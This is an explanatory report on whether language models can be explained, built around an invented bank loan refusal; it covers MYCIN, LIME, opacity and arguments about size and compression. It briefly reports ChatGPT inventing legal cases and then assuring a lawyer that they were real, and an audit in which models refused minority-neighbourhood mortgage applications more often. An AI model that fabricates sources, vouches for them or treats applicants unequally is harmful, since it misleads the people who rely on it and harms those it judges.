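# Can Language Models Be Explained? Opacity, Trust and Responsibility

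## Language models and the demand for explanations

A language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula loosely inspired by nerve cells, that developers train on text to predict the next piece of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason and act. People use these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, draft decisions about other people. When a decision goes against someone, they usually want to know why. This is unusually hard to answer with a language model, and secrecy is only a small part of the reason. The engineers who built the model can inspect every number in it but still cannot fully explain why it produced one answer rather than another. A research field called explainable AI, or XAI, has developed to address this problem.

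### From text to answer

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer the network multiplies and adds the numbers, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The multipliers are the model's parameters, and there can be trillions of them. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same from one question to the next. The numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input are its activations, and these change with the input.

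The last layer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to them, a step called sampling. In the usual formula, a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The application is" and there are only three possible next tokens: "declined" with a score of 2, "approved" with 1 and "incomplete" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5, the probability of "declined" rises to about 87 percent. At 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so a page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

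Sampling is one reason a model can give different answers to the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of what general-purpose AI can do and how companies build it, lists inconsistent outputs for identical inputs among the weaknesses of current systems. Researchers who need repeatable results can set the temperature to zero, as Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues did for *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of four small models on mortgage applications. But getting the same answer every time does not explain why the model gave it.

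Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, reasoning that they write out before or while they answer. The model generates this reasoning token by token, as it does any other text, and each finished sentence becomes part of the input for what follows, so the model can work through a long problem in smaller steps. A chain of thought need not contain all the work behind an answer, even though it looks very much like a list of reasons. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing the reasoning out.

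Users normally interact with a system that contains one or more models, along with written instructions, filters, databases and the software that connects them. Some answers are explained by something outside the model, such as an instruction an employee wrote, and studying the model alone would not reveal it.

### What training leaves behind

A programmer who wants a computer to refuse loans to heavily indebted firms writes a line of code that does so. Anyone with access can later find that line, and perhaps the memo that prompted it. A language model instead acquires its behaviour through training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network over weeks or months. At each position, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm compares them with the token that came next. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates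 whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right token more probable, then shifts the parameter slightly in that direction. Post-training adjusts the same parameters towards other goals. Developers supply examples of good answers, or reward outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

Nobody writes down a reason at any point in training. A developer could log every change to every parameter, but a typical entry would show only that one number among billions rose slightly because the next word on some web page was "collateral". No entry would describe how the finished model treats collateral in a loan application, because that is the combined effect of a vast number of such changes.

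The strategies that a model learns this way "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers can recover some of them afterwards. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. No one programmed this method. At the time, a person needed a few hours to understand the trace of the model's computation, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the trace captured only a fraction of that computation.

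Researchers disagree about how much further this work can go. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he offers as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons, the network's basic units, in models with up to trillions of parameters. But according to Lindsey, Anthropic's own team has moved its main effort away from fully explaining the mechanism and towards safety work that should be useful sooner. The two positions can be reconciled, since someone might know what most of the parts do and still be unable to say why one particular letter came out as it did.

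Developers routinely change a language model's behaviour by training it further, without knowing the mechanism. The worry raised in American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025), that nobody can repair a technology they do not understand, therefore seems too strong as stated. Understanding may still matter even if the model works, because developers lack a good way of telling what else the training has changed.

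### Programs that could print their rules

Explanation was once a selling point of AI. In *Unexplainable Explainable AI*, Kim writes that the word "explainable" entered the field in 1975 with a rule-based decision system. Kim observes that the word described something the technology did well, but has since become a demand that the technology do better. The systems of that period were expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and their treatment.

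In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, the program might ask whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the purpose of the question (to determine the category of the organism), three facts already established about the organism, and the text of Rule 037. By that rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism belonged to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moved up one level to Rule 003, which used the category to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see where a fact had come from. For one of the three facts, the program replied that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question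 11.

MYCIN used a simple method to explain its reasoning. Every rule was built from a stock of 60 parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule by filling in blanks. It also kept a tree of its goals, recording which rules it had tried for each and why any had failed. A bank could keep an equally complete record of a language model by storing every activation, but that record would consist of numbers that no one has labelled, whereas MYCIN's entries were already statements about medicine.

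MYCIN could not explain everything it did. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that they conveyed little. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The program could print this rule but could not add that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, because the people who wrote the rule had left that out. Nor could it justify the order in which it tried its rules, which was the order in which someone had entered them. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to defend rules they followed, the doctors very often could not. A printed rule answered "why" in the sense of which step the program was taking, but not in other senses, such as why anyone should believe the rule.

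### One refusal and three people who ask about it

In an invented case, a furniture maker with eleven employees applies to its bank for a loan to buy a new saw. The bank puts the application through a system built around a language model, and the model drafts a refusal citing weak cash flow. A loan officer has to sign the letter or overrule it. The company that built the model is the provider, and the bank, which uses it to deal with people, is the deployer.

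The story is plausible. Banks already let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tests five models as aids to human underwriters on small business loans. Small firms may have particular reason to worry. In *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, Spiegel (2026) finds that heavier AI use at banks is associated with a smaller share of small business lending, perhaps because AI helps most with hard data such as credit scores and least with what a banker learns from knowing the owner. This finding is a correlation across banks and covers all kinds of AI, not only language models.

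When the applicant asks why the bank refused, she wants to know what counted against her firm, whether the bank got something wrong, and what she could change before she tries again. A diagram of the network would not help her find out any of this.

The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the draft letter. The reason stated in it may help, but he also needs to know how often such drafts are wrong, for what kinds of firm, and whether this firm is one of those kinds. A record of past errors might help him more than any explanation of this letter.

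The public authority that supervises the bank needs to know whether the system is sound, and even an excellent explanation of one letter is almost no help with that. The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues shows why. They took applications that real lenders had denied and gave each one to four models twice, making 8,373 pairs. The finances were the same in both versions, but one had a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other a mostly white one, in the same metropolitan area and with similar relative incomes. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was in New York, where one model refused 54.7 percent of the versions from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 percent of the versions from mostly white ones. When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority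 neighbourhood. The models were small and the prompt stated the minority share of the population outright, so these gaps are a poor guide to any actual bank. Still, a person reading a single refusal and its reasons would have noticed nothing wrong, because the pattern appeared only across thousands of pairs.

The three askers differ in what they want to do and in what they want explained. "Why this answer?" is about a single event, the draft that came out on a certain afternoon. If sampling gave a refusal a 60 percent chance when the software drew the decisive token, a true account of the event includes chance, which the furniture maker is unlikely to accept as a reason. "How does the model work?" is about a mechanism that handles every application alike. "Why was it built and used this way?" is about people, and the answer lies in contracts, budgets and minutes of meetings. Kim illustrates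 the last point with a simple spam filter that treats every word in an email as independent of the others. Anyone patient enough can trace its arithmetic from start to finish, but they can't learn from the arithmetic alone that the designers assumed independence for convenience, without logical grounds.

### Explainable, interpretable, transparent

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these distinctions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, points out that some authors separate interpretability from explainability and others use the words interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and academia. Ten of them tied interpretability to the model's internals, and explainability came across as the broader term. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) instead calls a model interpretable if developers and domain experts can follow it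 directly, and uses "explainable AI" for putting a second, approximate model or a set of importance scores on top of a model that they cannot follow.

"Transparent" is used even less consistently. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) makes it the umbrella term for the other two and defines it as having internal mechanisms that people without technical training can access and understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats it as a property of the whole system and its governance. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, uses it to mean that users can obtain information about the inner workings. No large language model today is transparent by the EU paper's definition, but on the pathology paper's approach a bank might run a fairly transparent system around a model that nobody understands.

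In the rest of this report, *explainable* always means explainable to someone and to some standard. A *technical explanation* describes the process inside the model that produced an output, and a *practical explanation* lets a particular person do something, such as contest a refusal. *Interpretability* appears only in *mechanistic interpretability*, the research that tries to find the parts and steps inside a trained network that cause its behaviour. *Transparency* refers to what providers and deployers disclose. *Opacity* means that some person cannot follow or survey a system's steps, so a model can be more opaque to an applicant than to its developers. *Unexplainable* is stronger than *unexplained*, which leaves open the possibility of a later explanation.

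The furniture maker's letter raises several questions. What would a good explanation of it have to achieve, and for whom? Is the model behind it impossible to explain, or has nobody explained it yet? How much of the process can researchers trace? If the applicant asks the model for its reasons, is there any reason to believe the answer? Can the loan officer reasonably trust a draft that no one can explain? What does the law entitle the applicant to be told, and what can the supervisor require the bank to show? If the refusal was a mistake and no one can say how it happened, who is responsible?

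## Technical explanation and practical explanation

Suppose the bank's engineers worked out the exact steps that led the model to refuse the furniture maker. They would have a technical explanation, but it might not help her. A sentence telling her which figure to correct would help her far more, even if nobody at the bank knew anything about those steps. People who disagree about whether anyone can explain a language model often have different kinds of explanation in mind, and an explanation can succeed as one kind but fail as the other.

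### A test for each kind

A technical explanation describes the process inside the model. It has to be true, meaning that the parts and steps it names must have caused the output in the way it describes. Researchers can check this by intervening. If an explanation attributes the refusal to a group of units that respond to late payments, then switching those units off should make a refusal less likely, by roughly the amount the explanation predicts. A true statement can still fail to explain an output, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. "The model multiplied matrices and predicted the next token" is true of every output of every language model, so it does not explain why this output was a refusal. The paper calls the mistake of treating such a statement as a causal explanation the "Re-description Fallacy".

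A practical explanation must serve a particular person's purpose, such as relying on, correcting, contesting or supervising an output, without misleading them. An experiment can test whether it serves that purpose. For example, a bank could give the explanation to half its loan officers and compare how many bad drafts each half signs. An explanation that works by giving someone a false belief relevant to what they do next is misleading, even if it serves their purpose.

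An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. It can also be plausible, meaning it convinces people, without being faithful to what caused the output. *Evaluating Explainability* therefore assesses consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness separately, in that order. This framework for medical imaging comes from the US Food and Drug Administration but is not agency policy.

### The same line under other names

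Several authors draw a similar but not identical distinction. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls an explanation "mechanismal" if it represents facts about the mechanism behind a prediction, such as the model's structure, training data or parameters. He contrasts these with "exoplanations", the text a language model generates when asked to explain itself. His distinction depends on where an account comes from, so he counts as mechanismal two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Their accounts would still have to be tested for truth, because an account derived from a model can be false of it. An exoplanation may or may not be a good practical explanation, but Sarkar thinks some help people to think critically about an answer.

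*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) separates tracing a mechanism from explaining at the level of content, where a justification is correct if it fits the structure of the domain. "Firms with weak cash flow default more often" would be correct as a statement about lending. But it might have played no part in a particular loan refusal, and would then mislead an applicant who took it for the reason.

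*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) contrasts algorithm-centred explanation with human-centred explanation, which takes in the whole organisation around a model. In its hypothetical example, a software seller named Aziz uses a pricing tool that recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it. He bids, and the client walks out. It would have helped him to know two things that studying the model would not have revealed: more than 65 percent of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, and a director had sold the same product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts.

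Pafla, Larson and colleagues (*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, 2026) go further and reserve the word "explainable" for systems that give people stable ways to check and change what happens. In their example, a clinic decides which patients with chest pain to fast-track by adding points: 1 for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage), 0.5 for being over 65, and minus 1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. A patient needs 2 points to be fast-tracked. One patient has 1.5 until the troponin result arrives, then 2.5, and any nurse can say why the decision changed. When the clinic asks a chatbot instead, the reasons it gives also change with the new result, but staff cannot check them against fixed factors. The same short formula is both the technical and the practical explanation of the points system, which may be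 why people expect the two to coincide elsewhere.

### Explaining to someone, for something

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they expect an answer relevant to their situation. According to Emad's *Governing the Black Box*, Tim Miller drew this conclusion from the social sciences in a 2019 review. What counts as an answer depends on the alternative the asker has in mind. If the furniture maker asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, weak cash flow may be a good answer. If she asks why it refused her but approved the joiner next door, whose cash flow is just as weak, the same answer doesn't explain the difference. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds that an answer to "why this rather than that?" must state facts, whereas a counterfactual explanation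 states what would have had to be different for the other outcome to occur.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. They hold that something is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purposes under discussion. For example, Mo can truly say that he understands his fridge if the purpose is keeping food fresh. When it breaks down, he no longer understands it because the purpose is now to repair it, even though he has forgotten nothing.

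They propose that, for any claim that a system is explainable, people first settle who needs the explanation and why. People would then work out which inferences that need requires, what information would support them, and who should supply it. For the loan officer, the information would include the record of past errors, which someone at the bank must have collected.

How explainable a model is depends on what the explanation is for. One model uses a linear formula with nine inputs to predict whether patients in a Beijing hospital will recover consciousness. It was right for 88 percent of patients in a validation set that included another hospital. Nyrup and Robinson judge it highly explainable for researchers, who can compare its inputs with earlier findings about the brain. The formula is less helpful to a doctor deciding whether to use it on a different population. It relies on brain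 activity that poverty, depression and medication can alter, and even with the whole formula, nobody knows enough about brains to tell how far such differences would upset its predictions.

Explanatory pragmatism also has an awkward consequence, which its defenders accept. If the only purpose of an explanation is to help a coma patient's relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, and the relatives believe in astrology, then a horoscope counts as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson reply that truth is nearly always among the purposes too, and that anyone who objects to the horoscope should argue openly about which purposes ought to count. That reply is fair in a philosophical discussion, but a bank could choose a convenient purpose, such as reducing complaints. This is a good reason to include the ban on misleading people in the definition of a practical explanation instead of leaving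 it to context.

### Zednik's questions

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) assigns a type of question to each role people have around a system that scores loan applicants for risk. He takes the roles from earlier work on machine learning and the questions from David Marr, who studied how brains process information. The table applies his scheme to the furniture maker's bank.

| Role | At the bank | Question |
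|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the application | What does the system output for this input? |
| Executor | Loan officer | Why: what does this output indicate about the firm? |
| Decision-subject | Furniture maker | Why: which facts about the firm counted? |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the system | Why: what information about them does it represent? |
| Examiner | Supervisory authority | Why: does it track ability to repay, or something it should not? |
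| Creator | Engineers | How does it turn the input into the output? |

A what-question asks for the function that maps inputs to outputs. A why-question asks what that function corresponds to in the world. Zednik illustrates the difference with an old and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A full description of its outputs would have shown only that they were correct, so someone had to compare them with the weather to discover why. Zednik concludes that many people need to look at the environment rather than inside the system.

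The scheme fits a risk score better than a language model. Zednik's system has a fixed list of inputs, such as income and date of birth, whereas a language model accepts any text, so even the clerk's what-question has no short answer. The scheme also gives the loan officer, the applicant and the supervisor the same type of question, although they need different things from the answer. Nyrup and Robinson object to starting from what each role happens to want. An applicant who does not want to contest a decision may still have a claim to be able to do so.

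### Are after-the-fact explanations only stories?

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) defines explainability in terms of understanding. A person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it, and an explanation consists of information about causal patterns. She grasps the explanation if she accepts it and can use it, for example to work out what a change would do. A model is explainable to her if it comes with a method that puts her in a position to understand why it made its decision. Understanding comes in degrees on this view, so an applicant can partly understand a decision without knowing what an engineer knows.

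Fleisher uses this account to defend tools such as LIME. To explain a refused application, LIME makes many altered copies of it, changing the salary in one and the debt in another, and runs them all through the original model. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

score = w₀ + w₁ × salary + w₂ × debt + …

The copies that differ least from the real application count most in the fitting. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the explanation, and a large weight on debt means that debt mattered a good deal in this case. Critics call the results rationalisations. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who describe such explanations as "fool's gold" that yields only "ersatz understanding". He restates their objection as an argument with three premises:

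1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. The explaining model represents the original with imperfect accuracy.
3. An explaining model with both of these defects probably gives no significant understanding of the original.

Fleisher accepts that LIME's equation is inaccurate and that it computes something different from the network. The difference is expected, because people use the equation for its simplicity. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes Cynthia Rudin, another critic, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original.

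Fleisher rejects only the third premise, using examples from science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. They do interact, and a more complicated equation accounts for this, but a student who learns the simple law still understands something new about gases. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats share food. If scientific models can misdescribe their objects this badly and still give understanding, then being different and inexact cannot by itself disqualify LIME.

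This seems right as a reply to an objection in principle, but it leaves open whether a given explanation is an idealisation or just wrong. Fleisher lists three signs of an idealisation: it makes the model simple enough to follow, it marks factors that make no difference by setting them to an obviously unreal value such as zero, and it suppresses some real causes so that the one of interest stands out. He concedes that these signs are fallible, since anyone can invent a simple falsehood. A model must also predict successfully to be trusted, and he admits that current tools often fall short. For example, LIME and SHAP sometimes identify different features as the most important for the same decision.

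Páez gives the example of a subway map, which distorts distances and the course of the tunnels but must show the right lines, stations and interchanges. The distortions are harmless to passengers changing trains but mislead anyone who uses the map to judge whether to walk. This suggests that an idealisation becomes a falsehood when someone acts on the part it gets wrong and has no way of knowing that it is wrong. Páez therefore requires explanatory models to be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed.

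LIME carries this risk when it explains a loan decision. It considers only small changes to the application, so it can give the size of the loan a weight near zero even if halving the loan would get the application approved. Fleisher defends the focus on small changes because applicants are more likely to be able to make them. But the furniture maker could easily ask for half the money and buy a second-hand saw. A physicist knows that the gas law's non-interacting molecules are a deliberate fiction, but an applicant who sees a bar of zero height next to "loan amount" will believe that the amount didn't affect the bank's decision.

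Experiments give some support to each side. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software highlighted the image regions that had influenced it. They also cite a study in which explanation methods generated reassuring results for untrained networks, which had learned nothing that an explanation could idealise.

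### Guidance in place of explanation

Perhaps most users of language models need no explanation of them, just as drivers manage without knowing how an engine works, provided they know the rules of the road. If someone drafts reports with a chatbot, knowing which words in the prompt influenced the answer doesn't tell her whether the answer is right or how to get a better one. She may also misread the explanation and become more confident than she should be. It would be more useful to teach her which tasks to give the chatbot, which prompts tend to produce bad answers, and which signs of error to look for, such as contradictions or odd-looking references. An institution can also test such guidance by measuring whether people who follow it make fewer and less serious mistakes.

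Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Sarkar recounts that one of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal databases. If the lawyers had followed a rule to look up every citation in a database, they would have caught the error without understanding the network. Sarkar similarly argues that when software writes spreadsheet formulas from plain English, explaining the formula helps users more than explaining the model that wrote it. Ehsan and Riedl ask how it would help a student doing homework to know what activates neuron 2142.

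All of this concerns people who use a model, but the furniture maker only sent her accounts to a bank. Advice about prompts and references doesn't explain why her application failed. In the driving comparison, she is closer to a pedestrian hit by a car, who can't learn from the rules of the road why this driver failed to stop. Whoever writes the guidance must also already know where the model tends to fail, though records of past errors can supply much of that knowledge without any account of the mechanism.

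### Four replies to the furniture maker

Suppose the refusal is based on a mistake. The accounts list sales of 160,000 for the latest quarter and 640,000 for the year, but the draft letter gives 160,000 as the annual figure. The bank could produce any of the following.

Engineers report that a cluster of units responding to low sales relative to debt raised the score of the token "declined", and that approval becomes more likely than refusal when they switch the cluster off. This technical explanation is tested and correct, and it might help an engineer repair the system. The furniture maker cannot use it, because it leaves out the misread figure.

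An account can be usable but false. The letter says that her firm has not been trading for long enough and invites her to apply again in a year. It is clear and polite, and she could follow it exactly, but she would then spend a year without the saw and might well be refused again for the real reason, which the letter did not give. An account like this can do more damage than silence, which might at least have led her to ask for a review.

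The bank gives an explanation that is both true and usable when it writes that the system treated one quarter's sales as the whole year's. Staff ran the original application twenty times and got seventeen refusals. When they stated the annual figure explicitly and ran it twenty more times, they got one refusal. With this explanation, the applicant can demand a correction, and the loan officer has grounds to overrule the draft. The supervisor would need more, such as a count of how often the system makes this error.

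The officer's list of checks requires him to compare every figure in a draft with the accounts, run the application again if a figure looks odd, and pass seasonal businesses to a colleague. These checks are guidance rather than an explanation, because they don't explain why the model refused this firm. Unlike any of the explanations, though, they would have caught the mistake before the letter went out.

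### Practical explanation without technical explanation

The letter about the misread sales figure is not based on a technical explanation. Bank staff changed an input and watched the output, without knowing anything about the steps in between. Páez and Hatherley and colleagues disagree about whether this is enough. Páez thinks that people who merely adjust inputs can form only weak generalisations, because real reasoning about what would have happened requires some knowledge of how the model works. Hatherley and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match the process behind the experts' judgements. They also cite an experiment in which after-the-fact explanations made people better at predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs.

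The answer depends on how much the explainer claims. The bank tested the change it describes to the furniture maker, so its explanation hardly has to generalise. If the bank told her that any firm with sales above 500,000 will get a loan, Páez's warning would apply, because forty runs of one application are very little evidence about other firms. A statement about the model's inner reasons would need evidence from inside the model. Even a technical explanation would not guarantee a practical one, as the doctor with the nine-input formula found.

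So a practical explanation does not need a technical one, but whatever it asserts must be true, whether that is how the output depends on the input, how often the system errs, or what the bank's staff did. A bank that has tested a reason against the model can justify giving it without knowing the steps the model took. If the bank has not tested the reason and simply prints what the model drafted, it has no grounds for thinking that the furniture maker would gain anything by acting on it.

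## Opaque, unexplained and unexplainable systems

Nobody at the furniture maker's bank can list the steps that led the model to refuse her. The provider may be keeping the steps secret, the staff may lack the training to follow them, or there may be too many for anyone to follow. Secrecy and lack of training have obvious remedies, but the number of steps may not, and that number is usually what people have in mind when they call language models unexplainable. To tell these obstacles apart, suppose the bank uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download.

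### What a download leaves hidden

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from how machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which people use them. Publishing the parameters ends the secrecy about them, but the provider may still withhold the training text, and the bank may withhold its written instructions to the model. Publication also doesn't fix technical illiteracy. If the furniture maker downloads the file, she will find a very long list of numbers and will need some mathematics and programming to see how the software uses them. An engineer with that training can follow any single multiplication but still cannot say what billions of them do together.

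Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, make a simpler distinction. They call opacity "accidental" if it comes from avoidable things such as poor documentation, a confusing interface or institutional secrecy, and "per se" if it comes from the model's complexity. In one of their examples, a welfare agency's algorithm rejects applicants without giving a reason. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons for each refusal, cites the rules and allows appeals, while the algorithm remains as complex as before. Much of what baffles the furniture maker may also be accidental opacity, and a download would not remove it, because the bank writes the letters.

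### Opaque to whom, and when

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" sometimes refers to a property of a system and sometimes to the situation of a person dealing with it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys combined both in one definition, which Creel (2020) quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are those that bear on whether anyone is entitled to rely on the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature that person is.

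Any large open-weight model is opaque to everyone at present. Whether it is essentially opaque depends on which details count as relevant. If every parameter is relevant, no human could know them all, but if a few thousand recurring patterns are enough to justify relying on the output, someone might learn them. The definition does not specify which details are relevant, so anyone who calls a model essentially opaque has taken a position on that question.

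Humphreys also described opaque processes as too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, holds that time matters for a different reason, because the responsible person has to be able to survey the steps soon enough to use them. On this view, a model could be opaque to a loan officer with ten minutes for each file but less so to an investigator with a year.

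Schliesser doubts that the investigator would make much progress. After an air crash, engineers work backwards from the flight recorder and the wreckage, and he sees nothing equivalent for language models. The bank could record every activation of an open-weight model, but activations are unlabelled numbers, unlike the altitudes and speeds on a flight recorder, which investigators already know how to read.

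### Where the opacity lies

Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of its algorithm, the logical rules that take an input to an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. A person can have one without the others. Climate modellers, for example, can read every line of their own code, but they have often added patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory. After enough patches, the program may no longer follow the algorithm they had in mind.

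An open-weight model does well on two of Creel's levels. The program that runs it is ordinary code, which an experienced programmer can follow. Anyone who runs it can also log what happened, although repeating a run exactly may require the same hardware, since different chips can round numbers differently. It lacks full functional transparency. Creel notes that a machine learning system involves two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one the system learns. Textbooks describe the learning algorithm, but nobody can state in full what a large language model has learned.

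Humphreys thought people should stop insisting on transparency where they cannot get it and improve opaque models by trial and error. Creel thinks this gives up too early, because a partial view may serve the purpose at hand. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, have considered using deep learning to decide which collisions to keep, a change some of them called "a nightmare". Their sorting procedure keeps only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. They need to know how the sorting works, not just how the code is organised, because they cannot inspect data they have thrown away.

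Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five properties that might make deep networks opaque. The networks are large, they compute with continuous values, and they are nonlinear, meaning that the output need not change in proportion to the input. Their internal variables have no assigned meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

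Most of the properties do not by themselves make a system opaque. A set of if-then rules that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, is nonlinear, as is a tax system with thresholds, but anyone can follow the rules. Internal variables need not confuse people either, since they already use "mass" as shorthand for volume times density. But if the rules grow to millions of nested conditions, people can no longer follow them. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to produce what he calls inference-opacity, in which experts cannot tell by inspection why, in general, an input leads to an output.

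Training-opacity means that experts cannot tell how the data led to a model's parameters. It arises because the model learns from examples in a particular order. Even a network with two parameters is affected, because training on thousands of examples has adjusted each one and usually nobody has recorded their order. Downloading the model removes neither this opacity nor the kind caused by size, because the file is just as large and contains no record of the order. If the provider also published the ordered data, experts would have even more to summarise. Søgaard compares the task to asking how someone became who they are.

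His conclusion about size needs a qualification that his own discussion suggests. A tree with a million branches that all end in "refuse" is enormous, but one word describes it. The large models he calls opaque are for problems that don't allow such a short description. Opacity therefore depends on the length of a model's shortest description, and the arguments for unexplainability differ in how well they account for this.

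### The size argument

In *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) call the internal reasoning of models with billions of parameters "fundamentally inscrutable". For a model with a trillion parameters, the argument for such claims is roughly as follows.

1. A complete account of the model has to include every parameter.
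2. Nobody can understand an account without at least reading it.
3. At one parameter a second, reading a trillion parameters takes about 31,700 years.
4. So nobody can understand a complete account of the model.

Even a small language model contains more information than a person could read in a year or memorize. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) calculates that someone reading day and night at the average English speed of 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format, so reading it would take about four years. Remembering it would be harder still, since the record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits.

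The argument's weak step is assuming that a complete account must list every parameter. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 25 sextillion molecules, or 25 billion for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model. Nobody could list their positions and speeds, yet the gas law explains the pressure in one line, so a system with many parts can still have a short explanation. Søgaard sees reason for some optimism about networks too, because researchers can often train a much smaller model to imitate a very large one. This suggests that the large model's behaviour has a shorter summary.

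The comparison has limits, though. Gas molecules are interchangeable and their individual movements average out, but a network whose parameters are shuffled at random stops producing sensible text. The gas law also describes the whole container and does not predict where one molecule will be in a minute. Similarly, scaling laws relate a language model's average error in predicting text to its size and the amount of training data, but they do not explain why the furniture maker received a refusal. A smaller imitation of a model may still be far too big to read. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 95% of parameters with only a small drop in performance, but this would leave a trillion-parameter model with 50 billion.

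The size argument shows that nobody can understand a large model by reading its parameters. To show that nobody can understand it at all, one would also have to rule out every shorter description of the model.

### The compression argument

One attempt to do this is a mathematical argument based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. A string that repeats "01" a million times is long, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a one-line program can print it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates f. Their complexities are written K(f) and K(g).

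1. Suppose that g is simpler than f, so that K(g) < K(f).
2. Suppose also that g gives the same output as f for every input.
3. Then the two functions are identical, and the shortest program for g also computes f.
4. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.
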